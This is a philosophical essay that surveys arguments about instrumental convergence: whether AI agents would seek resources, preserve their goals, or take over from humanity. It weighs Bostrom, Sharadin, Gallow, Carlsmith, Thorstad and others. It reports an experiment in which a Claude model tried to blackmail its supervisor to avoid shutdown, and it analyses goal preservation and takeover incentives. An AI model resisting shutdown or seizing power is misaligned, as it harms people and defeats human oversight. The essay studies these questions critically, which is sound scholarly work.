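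The contrastive account separates two claims in Bostrom's argument. The first is that almost any agent has a reason to seek extreme resources rather than none. Sharadin accepts this but thinks it is harmless, because agents will rarely have to choose between extreme resources and none. People could make such choices even rarer, for example by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. The second claim is that almost any agent has a reason to seek extreme resources rather than moderate ones. Such a reason would be dangerous, but Sharadin denies that almost every agent has it. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and a vast fortune would defeat the goal of someone who wants to belong to the middle class.

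Contrastive promotion also changes which reasons count as absent and which as outweighed. In the earlier example of an agent with a 0.4 chance of finding better hardware, the possible gain was a reason to look under the weighing model, but a slightly stronger reason outweighed it. If we apply Sharadin's test to expected digits, looking does not promote the goal relative to computing at once, so the agent has no reason to look rather than compute, though it still has a reason to look rather than sit idle. Under both accounts, the agent should compute at once. The weighing model has the advantage of showing that the hardware would have been useful, which matters to an observer who wants to know what would happen if the odds improved.

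Some philosophers explain promotion without probability. On their account, an action promotes a goal when it brings the world closer to what the goal requires. Counting one more grain of sand, for example, promotes the goal of counting them all. Sharadin argues that merely having resources does not promote a goal in this sense unless the goal itself involves having them. But taken alone, this account would rule out too many ordinary reasons. Someone who wants to dig a hole has a reason to buy a shovel, even though buying it does not make the hole any deeper. Sharadin acknowledges that defenders of the account usually count raising the probability of success as promotion too, which raises the question of the baseline again.

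### Spending resources on certainty

Bostrom has a reply to the gum case. An agent can always use spare resources to become more certain of reaching its goal, as his agent does when it keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips. A dollar may not guarantee the gum, since the store might be closed or the dollar counterfeit, but someone with a million dollars could have a second buyer waiting at another store.

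This shows that a million dollars could be slightly more useful to *have*, even for buying gum, but not that there is a reason to pursue a million dollars rather than go to the store. The person wants the gum right now, and pursuing the money would make them miss their chance. Sharadin's conclusion therefore holds for this goal, though the claim that both sums make success equally likely is not quite right.

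The reply is stronger when the goal has no deadline. Suppose an agent wants to buy a stick of gum at some point, buys one, and then thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it made a mistake. Another check that catches and corrects half of such mistakes would raise its probability of success by one in two million. If extreme resources would allow more such checks than moderate resources, the agent has a genuine reason, however small, to seek extreme resources. Even Gallow's milk carrier could have such a reason after its delivery, because "as soon as possible" does not set a time after which correcting a mistake is useless. If it had to deliver the milk within ten minutes, checking after that would not help.

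Checking also promotes a goal only if it can change the outcome. If an agent could not correct a mistake, becoming more confident that it has the gum does not help it have the gum. Extra certainty does not help someone who wants to be middle class either, because the fortune needed to pay for the checks would take them out of the middle class. Bostrom's reply therefore extends the reason for acquiring resources to many modest goals, but not all.

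For open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, it is much more plausible that extreme resources are always better than moderate ones. Sharadin responds that Bostrom has not shown that most of the goals a superintelligent agent might have are open-ended. Sharadin also argues that extreme resources can be better to have without being better to pursue, because pursuing them is typically harder and can go wrong in ways that do more damage than a failed attempt to get moderate resources.

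The second response is weakest in the situation that worries Bostrom most. If a single self-replicating probe could gradually colonize much of the universe, an agent that wanted only moderate resources might have to do extra work to design a probe that stops copying itself. Acquiring extreme resources would then take little more effort than acquiring moderate ones. An agent with an open-ended goal and no rivals would have a reason to choose the extreme option, even on the contrastive account. Sharadin's response is more convincing for an agent that faces rivals or lacks the technology.

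### Whether an agent must keep its goal

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, raises a more basic objection to the case for goal preservation. It argues that an agent can abandon its goal without being instrumentally irrational. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends on the basis of reasons. The convergence thesis concerns means-rationality, so its defenders cannot reply that the agent had no good reason to give up its end.

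Suppose that on Monday an agent has the goal of calculating digits of pi on Tuesday, when a computer will become available. It drops the goal on Monday night and leaves the computer switched off on Tuesday. By the time it can calculate any digits, it no longer has the goal of doing so. According to Southan and colleagues, an agent that changes its goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has.

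A distinction about the form of instrumental reasons helps to explain the appeal of this argument. Mark Schroeder's *Instrumental Mythology* contrasts two principles. On the "wide" principle, there is a reason to make it true that if you have the end, you take the means. On the second, if you have the end, there is a reason to take the means. Someone who wants to catch a train and must leave now can satisfy the wide principle by leaving or by ceasing to want to catch it. Only the second principle implies that they have a reason to leave. The convergence thesis needs something like the second principle, because it infers reasons for particular means from agents' goals.

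The most direct reply to Southan and colleagues is that the agent makes its mistake on Monday night. It still wants the digits then, and it knows that it will not calculate them if it loses the goal, so keeping the goal is a means to getting them. Throwing away the only key to the computer room would likewise be irrational on Monday, even though the calculation would not fail until Tuesday.

Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational for agents to deprive themselves of means they will need, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. An agent that gives up its goal, unlike one that gives up a key it needs, no longer has a goal it could fail to achieve.

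Whether this exception is justified depends on how the agent should evaluate the future. Suppose it will produce 100 digits if it keeps its goal. If it switched to the goal of making paperclips, it would make 100. If it switched to the easier goal of printing the letter A, it would print 1,000. Let each item be worth one unit to an agent that wants it.

| Choice on Monday | Value by Monday's goal | Value by the goal the agent will have on Tuesday |
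|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal of calculating digits | 100 | 100 |
| Switch to making paperclips | 0 | 100 |
| Switch to printing the letter A | 0 | 1,000 |

If the agent judges by Monday's goal, it should keep that goal. Expected utility theory normally works this way, with the agent's present utility function ranking all the outcomes. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip maximizer wondering whether to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. The relevant question is which choice would lead to more paperclips. If the agent instead judges by the goal it will have on Tuesday, it may switch to paperclips, but it also has a strong reason to switch to whatever goal is easiest to satisfy.

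Southan and colleagues conclude only that dropping a goal is not irrational, so they do not need to claim that agents should judge by their later goals. But an expected utility maximizer with Monday's goal ranks keeping it above dropping it by 100 to 0, so for that agent dropping the goal is irrational. To avoid this result, they have to deny that means-rationality requires maximizing expected utility in such cases. Their argument is more secure for an agent whose goal at each moment concerns only that moment. Such an agent does not care now about digits it could calculate tomorrow, so it has no instrumental reason to ensure that it will still want them.

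Another reply is that nobody can have a goal and be indifferent to losing it. Someone who says their goal is to finish a report, but who would happily take a pill that removed any wish to finish it, may never have had that goal. This is plausible for many human goals, but it is riskier to assume it about every possible agent, because the convergence thesis is supposed to cover agents very unlike people.

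Even if the timing argument succeeds, it does not show that the reason to preserve a goal is merely apparent. On Monday night, keeping the goal makes the digits more likely than dropping it does, so by Sharadin's test the agent has an instrumental reason to keep the goal rather than drop it. Southan and colleagues deny that instrumental rationality *requires* the agent to keep it, but an agent can have a reason to do something it is not required to do. Gallow, who works with expected utility, finds some bias toward preserving desires even among agents whose desires are random.

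The reason to keep a goal can also fail in ways unrelated to timing. In an example from the 2021 paper, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If refusing would prevent the maximizer from ever making another paperclip, keeping its goal would serve no purpose, and the threat would undercut the usual reason. If refusing left it some chance of escape, it would have a reason to refuse, but the likely losses might outweigh that reason. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion. This agent has no reason to protect its present lack of compassion.

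### Appearances to an observer and to the agent

A merely apparent reason can mislead an observer, the agent or both, and the consequences for prediction depend on who is misled. Suppose an agent that wants only to buy gum right now walks past an open safe. An observer who does not know its goal may think it has a reason to take the money. The agent has a dollar and knows it needs no more, so it sees no reason to take the money. The observer's mistake does not affect what the agent does, so a prediction based on it would probably fail.

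Suppose an agent wants digits of pi, and its operators have built a decoy data center with no processors inside. Taking it over would produce no digits, so there is in fact no reason to do it. But the agent thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the data center works, in which case it would yield 50 extra digits. The attempt would use computing time that could have produced 10 digits. The agent therefore expects a net gain of 0.9 × 50 − 10 = 35 digits, so it tries. The operators know that the reason is only apparent, but they can predict the attempt because they know what the agent believes.

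The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Taking over the decoy is a suitable means given the agent's beliefs, but not given the facts. The agent therefore makes no error in reasoning, even though the reason it acts on does not exist.

If Bostrom is right that more intelligent agents are better at recognizing their true instrumental reasons, they will fall for fewer decoys, although a careful enough deception could still give them misleading evidence. But greater intelligence in the agent does not correct an observer's mistakes about its goal. A very intelligent agent that wants only gum is, if anything, less likely to take the money by mistake, so its behavior will differ more reliably from what the mistaken observer expects.

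An observer may also know the agent's goal and beliefs but apply the wrong theory of rational choice. Theories differ, for example, on whether an agent should give in to a threat or hold to a policy of refusing, because such a policy might discourage threats. The 2021 paper suggests that working out which theory is correct may be crucial to understanding how a superintelligent AI would reason. Until then, an observer may see a reason to give in where the agent sees none.

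Some philosophers would say that an agent can be wrong about its reasons even when it is right about which means would achieve its goals. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz discusses a murderer who cannot create a reason to poison the intended victim just by making the killing a goal. He also considers the thought that people who neglect the means to their evil or worthless ends are irrational in the same way as anyone else who neglects the means to their ends. If adopting a goal does not create reasons, then an agent with a worthless goal has no normative reason to acquire computers for it, however useful they would be. The agent may still treat their usefulness as a reason and acquire them, so the lack of a normative reason would not be grounds for changing a prediction of its behavior.

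## What follows from a genuine reason that can be outweighed

Even if nearly every agent has a genuine reason to gain more power, that reason might be too weak to affect what most of them do. An agent's decision depends on how strong the reason is for that agent and on what weighs against it, and the claim only describes how many agents have the reason.

### How heavy a shared reason is

Even a tiny increase in the chance of achieving a goal can give an agent an instrumental reason. If a thousand agents with different goals each have a 0.9 chance of success, and taking over a power station would raise each agent's chance to 0.9001, then all of them have a reason to take it over. But the reason is so weak that an agent should not try if the attempt has more than about a one in 9,000 chance of ruining its goal. The reason is no stronger for any one agent just because the other 999 share it.

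A widely shared reason can also be a strong one. For example, an agent that cannot start work without the power station has a very strong reason to get it. The claim that nearly every agent has some reason to gain power is compatible with that reason being weak or strong.

Sharadin suspects that convergent reasons are very weak, perhaps as weak as a reason can be. Sharadin's main paper asserts this without defending it, so the claim carries less authority than the paper's detailed argument about promotion. Sharadin leaves the defense to a 2024 companion paper, *How Strong Are The Instrumental Reasons to Destroy Humanity?*, which is not listed among Sharadin's publications on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers.

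Sharadin also suggests that an agent with a reason to acquire extreme resources will often have strong reasons to acquire moderate ones, and leaves open which reasons would prevail. Suppose an agent's chance of success is 0.5 with no resources, 0.9 with moderate resources and 0.91 with extreme resources. Extreme resources raise its chance of success by 0.41 compared with having none, but by only 0.01 compared with moderate resources. If the agent could get moderate resources instead, a slightly higher risk of failure in pursuing extreme ones would cancel that 0.01 gain.

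### The step from usefulness to pursuit

Gallow uses the example of refusing to chase a billion dollars to object to inferring that an agent will probably pursue something from the fact that it would be useful. We can know how useful the money would be without knowing what the agent would have to give up to pursue it, how likely the pursuit is to succeed or what else the agent could do. A defender of the thesis might answer that the refusal is only one exception, which does not refute a claim about what is likely, but that would not justify the inference.

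The argument that Gallow criticizes for its use of "will be incentivised" runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost any AI will be incentivised to gain power.
2. A rational AI does what it is incentivised to do.
3. Therefore, almost any rational AI will try to gain power.

If "incentivised" means that the AI would benefit from having power, the first premise is plausible but the second is false. If it means that pursuing power would be rational on balance, the second premise is true but the first is what the argument was supposed to prove. If it means that the AI has a pro tanto reason to pursue power, the first premise may be true, but the second is still false, because rational agents often act against some of their reasons.

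An agent with several goals may also refuse to sacrifice the others for one of them, as Thorstad points out. He would refuse to rob a bank, for example, even if his escape were guaranteed. Better technology can remove the practical obstacles to an act without making the agent object to it any less.

An agent that wants only digits of pi would have no such scruples. This follows from its goal, and the usefulness of power does not show that other agents would lack them too.

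### When almost nothing opposes the reason

Bostrom mainly replies that even a weak reason to expand is enough once self-replicating probes make expansion easy. With mature technology, a superintelligence could use extra matter and energy to think faster, run for longer, or build backup systems and defenses, and such projects could easily use more than one planet's resources. People accumulate far more than they need to survive, partly for status, mates and influence, but Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence with no social rivals would therefore stop at a modest level.

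In expected utility terms, an option that is better by a trillionth of a unit is still better. Another batch of resources is therefore worth acquiring exactly when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss, however small both are. Bostrom can accept that each batch would help much less than the one before. Expansion could still continue indefinitely, as long as the gain from each batch stayed larger than the loss.

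Bostrom argues that an impatient agent need not eventually stop launching probes, because it cares less about distant costs as well as distant benefits. Suppose that a probe launched in year *t* costs *c* and returns a benefit *b* after *L* years, and that the agent multiplies value by *d* for each year of waiting. The probe's present value is then *d*^*t* × (*d*^*L* × *b* − *c*). The launch date affects only the factor outside the brackets, so if one launch is worthwhile, a later launch on the same terms is too.

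The delay *L* matters more. If the agent discounts by 1 percent a year and the benefit takes 1,000 years to arrive, the benefit must be worth about 23,000 times what the agent gives up to launch. An impatient agent might therefore never begin to expand. Bostrom similarly concedes that an agent with a very high discount rate might not think technology worth developing.

In Bostrom's extreme case, an agent keeps testing its 32 paperclips, and he assumes that the testing has no relevant downside. If the agent cares only that there are 32 good paperclips, using time and electricity is not in itself a downside for it. Only a risk to the paperclips can count against acquiring more resources.

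Suppose the agent's goal has a one-in-a-million chance of going unfulfilled if it stops now. More resources could at best eliminate that chance. If getting them carries a chance *f* of losing the paperclips, the agent's probability of success is at most 1 − *f* if it tries and 0.999999 if it stops, so trying can be worthwhile only if *f* is less than one in a million. Each successful test leaves less doubt to remove, so the agent should accept even less risk to run the next one.

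Bostrom's example correctly assumes that even a weak pro tanto reason is decisive when nothing opposes it. Such a reason could easily lead the agent to order another measuring gauge. Taking resources from people who might resist is different, because their resistance could endanger the paperclips. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith discusses a version with one paperclip and finds it instructive mainly because it shows how little downside Bostrom imagines a takeover having. Even a 1 percent chance that the attempt would get the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed would make the plan less appealing. If stopping leaves a one in a million chance of failure, the attempt is 10,000 times as risky.

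Gallow objects more generally that calling an action's downsides small for an agent assumes something about its desires. This objection succeeds for some downsides but not others. Probes that take less matter and work to build leave more of both for any agent that has another use for them. But an agent that wants distant galaxies left as they are would dislike the disturbance colonization causes, which is just as great however easy the probes are to build. Mature technology can therefore reduce the downsides for many different agents, but the total could still be large for an agent whose goals are unknown.

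### What would make a takeover worthwhile

Carlsmith's essay identifies five factors that determine whether an AI's incentives favor trying to take over the world. The AI compares its favorite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", which is its favorite plan that does not involve takeover. The factors are how much it values that alternative, how much it values having taken over, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over ("inhibition"), how likely it is to succeed, and how bad it would find failure.

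A simple formula shows how these factors interact, though Carlsmith does not assume that they combine so simply. Let *B* be the value of the benign alternative, *T* the value of having taken over, *I* the inhibition, *F* the value of a failed attempt and *p* the chance of success. The attempt is worthwhile if *p*(*T* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* is greater than *B*. In the table, *T* is 100 and *F* is 0.

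| Value of the benign alternative | Inhibition | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | More than 90% |
| 90 | 5 | More than about 95% |
| 90 | 15 | No chance is high enough |
| 20 | 0 | More than 20% |
| 20 | 15 | More than about 24% |

In every row, the AI would prefer the result of a successful takeover to the benign alternative, so it has a pro tanto reason to try, but whether it should try varies widely. When the alternative is worth 90, even a mild dislike of the necessary steps can rule out an attempt that is certain to succeed.

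According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments avoid this complexity by assuming that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is almost certain, the AI can ignore the consequences of failure. If it has enough routes, it can find one that involves nothing it dislikes. For example, an AI with a strong aversion to lying might find a way to mislead people that it does not define as lying. Even a very slight preference for having taken over would then be enough to make it try. But if the only routes involve hacking data centers or deceiving people, designers may be able to block them with fairly crude inhibitions.

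Even if taking over is easy, the AI has to want the result. Carlsmith observes that someone might like to be given a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want to rule the wasteland left by a nuclear attack on it. Other goals can also favor the benign alternative. Suppose you want to spend the next week with your family and to make one paperclip. Conquering the world would make you slightly more certain of getting the paperclip, but you would have to spend a month away from your family, so you would probably stay home. A defender could reply that a sufficiently powerful AI could take over without giving up the equivalent of that week, but this requires an even stronger assumption about the AI's power.

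In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett argues that a takeover could be easy and still not be worthwhile. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labor and lawfully buy a vast number of them. He adds that the benefits of takeover relative to compromise can shrink as takeover becomes easier. This could happen if people offer better terms to an AI they expect to win a fight.

Another commenter thinks an AI would place almost no value on the best benign alternative, because it would share almost none of our values. If so, *B* is close to zero, and even a poor chance of success might justify an attempt. Barnett's position requires only that people can offer the AI something useful, and this doesn't depend on shared values. For example, a paperclip maximizer could trade with a steel mill. The commenter's view is more plausible if the AI wants so much that anything people could offer would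 be trivial compared with what it could take.

### From some power to catastrophic power

An agent can have decisive reason to gain some power without having decisive reason to gain enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad discusses an attempt to get from the first kind of reason to the second by arguing that future AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that their goals will be undesirable from a human perspective. But an AI that slightly overvalued people's drinking green tea would be misaligned in this sense without being much of a threat.

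Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment serious enough that an AI's reasons to disempower humans could outweigh its reasons not to. One is "catastrophic underweighting", in which the AI treats human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. The other is "rapid swamping", in which the AI values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the badness of disempowerment. Suppose an AI values every trillion digits of pi at 1 and human disempowerment at −1,000. If seizing power would gain it 5,000 trillion digits, their value of 5,000 would outweigh the harm, but 500 trillion digits would be worth only 500 and would not.

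Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, gives an example of how a badly specified goal could have this effect. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumors so that it can test treatments. Thorstad replies that this is a danger mainly for systems given their goals as simple, rigid instructions. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with this sole aim and then asked whether it would consider infecting people, it refused and gave moral reasons.

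That answer shows that a system can identify the reasons against a harmful plan, but it is weak evidence about how much those reasons would affect what it does. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories: Responses to Critics*, cite experiments in which newer models behaved badly when given the opportunity. In one case, Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. These results show that models sometimes act against moral considerations, though blackmailing a supervisor is far from seeking control of humanity.

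The same three philosophers debated with Rory Svarc how strongly AIs would desire power. In *AI Survival Stories*, they appealed to instrumental convergence to cast doubt on the hope that powerful AI systems will spare humanity because destroying it would not serve the systems' goals. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that the three fail to show that such systems would engage in destructive conflict with humanity.

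Svarc grants for the sake of argument that some AI systems will pursue power, but the convergence thesis would still not indicate how far they will pursue it or what they will give up for it. Parents need some power to care for their children, but more power is not always in a parent's "all-things-considered best interests", however much they already have. Cappelen and his co-authors suggest that more capable agents tend to use more resources. Svarc answers that such agents' goals may also become more varied, and might include deferring to people or avoiding violence. Svarc admits that this is speculative, but it is enough to challenge an argument that depends on such goals being absent or weak.

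According to Svarc, the original argument needs a much stronger premise, which Svarc calls Instrumental Power Risk. This is the claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is an AI's best chance of achieving its all-things-considered goals, even if doing so causes destruction to humanity. A pro tanto reason to gain power does not establish this claim, because the claim is about the balance of reasons.

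Cappelen and colleagues largely concede the point. They agree that AIs might want power without wanting it strongly enough to seek human extinction, much as a state can seek power and still care somewhat about people in other countries. But they say they meant only to argue that alignment is less likely to succeed, not to prove that it would fail.

They also propose strengthening the argument by assuming more about the AIs' environment. People might constantly destroy AIs and replace them with better models, take what the AIs produce, and frustrate most of their goals. A desire for power or survival would then be more likely to lead to catastrophe. In Carlsmith's terms, bad treatment lowers the value of the best benign alternative, so the reason to seize power is more likely to prevail. This also means that people can reduce the danger by treating AIs better.

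Cappelen and colleagues divide the risk into three probabilities: that an AI will seek power and self-preservation, that people will treat it very badly, and that catastrophe will follow if both happen. For illustration, if the first is 0.5, the second is 0.4 whether or not the AI seeks power, and the third is 0.2, their product is 0.04. If the chance of successful alignment would otherwise be 70 percent, and this risk is independent of the others, the chance falls by 2.8 points to 67.2 percent. Cappelen and colleagues say a reduction of a few percentage points is enough, because instrumental convergence is only one of their grounds for doubting that alignment will succeed.

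This is a good defense of their modest conclusion, because a reason that rarely prevails can still raise a risk by a few percentage points. Such a reason would not support the stronger claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. The first probability is already about what AIs will do. The usefulness of power is some evidence for it but doesn't determine its value.

Their reply includes two further points about the comparison with states. First, states deter one another because they have comparable power, and people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. In the formula above, deterrence works by lowering the chance of success or making failure worse, so an AI that could not fail would have no such reason to hold back. Second, Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of thousands of years, which leaves much more time for something to go wrong. If the risk were 0.1 percent a year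 and each year were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 years would be about 63 percent. But the years might not be independent, because an AI that holds back out of a strong and stable concern for people could hold back every year for the same reason.

### What an observer can infer

A pro tanto reason to gain power does affect what an observer should expect, and under some simplifying assumptions we can state exactly how much. Suppose the reason has weight *w*, and let *N* be the balance of the agent's other reasons, which is positive if they favor gaining power and negative if they oppose it. Assume that the weights add, that the agent acts on the total, and that it does nothing if the total is zero. Without the reason, the agent pursues power only if *N* is above zero, but with it, *N* need only be above −*w*. The reason therefore raises the probability of pursuit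 by the probability that *N* is above −*w* but not above zero.

If *N* is equally likely to be anywhere between −50 and 50, a reason of weight 1 raises the probability of pursuit from 50 to 51 percent, and a reason of weight 30 raises it to 80 percent. If there is instead a 40 percent chance that the other reasons balance exactly or do not exist, and *N* is otherwise spread as before, the reason of weight 1 raises the probability from 30 to about 71 percent. A light reason can therefore justify a confident prediction, but only if the observer has independent grounds for thinking that the other reasons are absent or nearly balanced.

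The prediction is safest when two options are otherwise equal by the agent's own standards. If two data centers would be equally good for calculating pi, but one has spare capacity that might be useful, at no extra cost or risk, we should expect the agent to choose that one. However, as Tarsney notes, an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they offer, which may limit the thesis's predictive value. For example, one option might bring more money and another more allies.

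The reason can also help explain an acquisition after the fact. If an agent that calculates pi has bought more computers, a good candidate explanation is that they are useful for the calculation. Confirming this would require evidence that the agent bought them for that purpose, such as a record of its planning or its refusal to buy equally cheap computers that could not run its software. Even if the explanation is correct, the purchase may not have been predictable, because the price might have explained a decision against it just as well.

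Finally, someone who accepts that an agent has a reason to seize a data center but expects it not to should be able to say what outweighs that reason. It might be the risk of failure, the availability of rented computers or concern for the owners. The answer matters because some of these considerations would disappear if circumstances changed. If the agent holds back only because there is a guard at the door, its restraint so far is no evidence that it will hold back when the guard leaves.

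## Whether the balance of reasons favors power for most goals

An observer who does not know an agent's goals cannot weigh its particular reasons, but can ask which option would be best for most of the goals it might have. Several mathematical models address this question by drawing an agent's goals at random, specifying a decision, and calculating which option has the highest expected utility. The agent has most reason to choose that option, at least within the model, so the results bear on the rational pursuit claim.

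### Even odds between two acts

Gallow gives each way the world might turn out, called a "world", a number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. Drawing the desires at random means letting chance pick these numbers, under three conditions. Every world has the same expected number, so none is favored in advance. Each number is as likely to exceed this average by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount. The numbers are also independent, so knowing how much the agent likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes another.

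The results depend partly on how much a description of a world includes. In what Gallow calls a "small world" decision, the description leaves out which act the agent chose, so two different acts could result in the same world. In a "grand world" decision, the description includes the act, so the agent may care about what it does as well as how things end up. Gallow mostly uses grand-world decisions because real agents live in a grand world. An agent that wants digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to put humanity's atoms to some other use, and a model should not rule out that preference in advance.

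Gallow proves that, under the three conditions, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. This is because every set of desires has a mirror image, in which a world 3 points above the average is instead 3 points below it. The mirror image is just as likely as the original, and it reverses the agent's ranking of any two acts. If seizing a data center was 5 points better than leaving it alone, it is 5 points worse in the mirror image. The result holds for both small and grand worlds, however complicated the two acts are.

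With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best option, even though any two are evenly matched. Suppose the numbers for all the worlds follow the same bell curve. If an act is certain to produce one world, its value varies as much as that world's number, so some agents will love it and others will hate it. If an act might produce any of many worlds, its value is an average of their numbers, which usually stays near the middle. Gallow measures this with the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of an act's possible worlds. The figure is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for two equally likely results, and 0.5 for four. The higher it is, the more likely the act is to be the best option, and also the worst. In Gallow's illustration, three acts that leave different amounts to chance have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent of being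 the best.

This is a bias toward acts that leave less to chance, and it does not obviously favor the means on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own intelligence may be unable to foresee what it will choose afterwards. The survival of a new and disruptive agent may make the future harder to predict than its destruction would. When Gallow posted a draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested that the bias would favor eliminating other agents, since a world without them would be more predictable. Gallow answered that people would respond unpredictably to an attempt to eliminate them, so the attempt might leave more to chance. Even if the bias favored elimination, it would not make it likely, just as someone who has to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034 but very unlikely to pick either.

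Gallow also proves that in a grand world decision with *n* acts, each act has at least a 1/2^(*n* − 1) chance of being the best, which is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four. An act beats any one rival half the time, and if it beats one, it is probably a good act by the agent's standards and so more likely to beat the next. No act in a one-off decision can have more than a 50 percent chance of being the best, because it has to beat every rival and it beats any particular one only half the time. So if a convergent means has to be one that a random agent is more likely than not to pursue, one-off decisions contain none. The 38 percent in the illustration counts as convergence only by Gallow's weaker standard, on which an act need only do better than an equal share.

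### Choices that lead to further choices

Power is useful mainly for what it lets an agent do later, so a one-off decision is a poor test of its value. Gallow therefore also considers two kinds of agent that make decisions in stages. A resolute agent chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and chooses its first step accordingly.

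Suppose an agent sees one prize a day for ten days. Each day it can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait, but on the last day it has to take the prize. A resolute agent has ten plans, and nine of them begin with waiting. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, there is a 90 percent chance that the agent will wait on the first day. A sophisticated agent compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, so it also has a 90 percent chance of waiting. No plan is more likely to be the best than any other, but the agent can still be much more likely than not to take a first step that keeps many plans open.

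A similar calculation favors keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them and certainly choose *a*. Even if it cares whether its desires change, keeping them lets it choose the better of two worlds, while changing them leads to only one. If the values of these three worlds come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent has a two in three chance of preferring to keep its desires. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though the result varies with the decision. The calculation also assumes that the agent judges the future by its present desires, so it does not answer *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to protect its goals.

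A bias toward having more options need not favor survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many plans begin with playing and only one begins with stopping, and randomly drawn desires include no special dislike of death, so a resolute agent will probably play. It is also unclear whether the bias threatens people, because other agents tend to force decisions on us and a future without humans might therefore contain fewer choices.

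### Whole plans and first moves

Jeremy Gillen, another commenter on the draft, argued that the even odds between plans don't matter, because the thesis is about first moves that the best plans for almost all goals share. Suppose an agent can make a million changes to the world. One plan consists of a million small edits, and another begins by improving the agent's technology and continues with 999,999 larger edits. These two plans may be equally likely to be best, as Gallow's theorem implies. But the best plan for almost every goal could still begin with improving technology, just as nine of the ten plans for the prizes begin with waiting.

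In *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, Gallow is confident about the theorem but not about what random agents would do in Gillen's example. If better technology allows more choices later, more plans will begin with improving technology, which favors improving it. If the results of better technology are less predictable, that counts against improving it. Gallow does not know which effect would be larger. Gillen then suggested removing both effects by making everything predictable and giving the agent the same number of actions whether or not it improves its technology. A small edit would change some feature of the world by 0.01, and a larger edit would change it by 0.1.

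Whether technology still has an advantage in this version depends on whether the agent values different worlds independently. If it does, and if equally many plans follow each first move, then each first move is equally likely to lead to the best world, regardless of the size of the edits. But other commenters found independence implausible, because an agent that likes one world will usually like a very similar world about as much. Small edits then lead to many worlds of nearly equal value, while larger edits lead to a more varied set, whose best member tends to be better.

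In a smaller example, suppose one first move leads to a choice among nine outcomes that hardly differ, and another leads to a choice between two outcomes that are unlike each other and unlike the nine. If the agent values all eleven independently, the probability that the best outcome is among the nine is 9/11, or about 82 percent. If it values the nine identically, they count as one outcome, and the probability falls to one third. Gillen's objection is therefore a good one if goals are sensitive to similarity, as most goals that people can describe are. But an observer then can't judge how much an agent's options are worth to it by counting them without also knowing which differences the agent cares about.

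Evan R. Murphy asked in a comment whether preserving a goal requires staying alive, since an agent that dies no longer has the goal. In Gallow's model, desires apply to entire histories of the world, including those in which the agent dies early or never exists, so a desire can be satisfied in the agent's absence. The bias is only against changing desires, and an agent that dies has not changed its desires, even though it has not kept them. A more basic objection was that any way of drawing goals at random is arbitrary, and that the only probabilities that matter are those of the goals AI training actually produces. Gallow chose the most natural distribution to be charitable to the thesis, and asked critics who dislike it to say which distribution the thesis refers to.

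### What counts as more power

Tarsney reaches a result more favorable to the thesis by comparing the positions an agent could get into. Each position offers a set of "lotteries", which are probability distributions over a fixed list of final outcomes. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "wider".

Tarsney also assumes less about random goals. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a set of goals more or less likely. The utilities can follow any pattern and need not be independent, but the agent almost certainly does not value every outcome equally.

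Tarsney defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between two positions. Power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every way of generating goals that meets the conditions.

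| Sense of "more power" | What the more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the other position, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | A set that extends beyond the other position's lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority, once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

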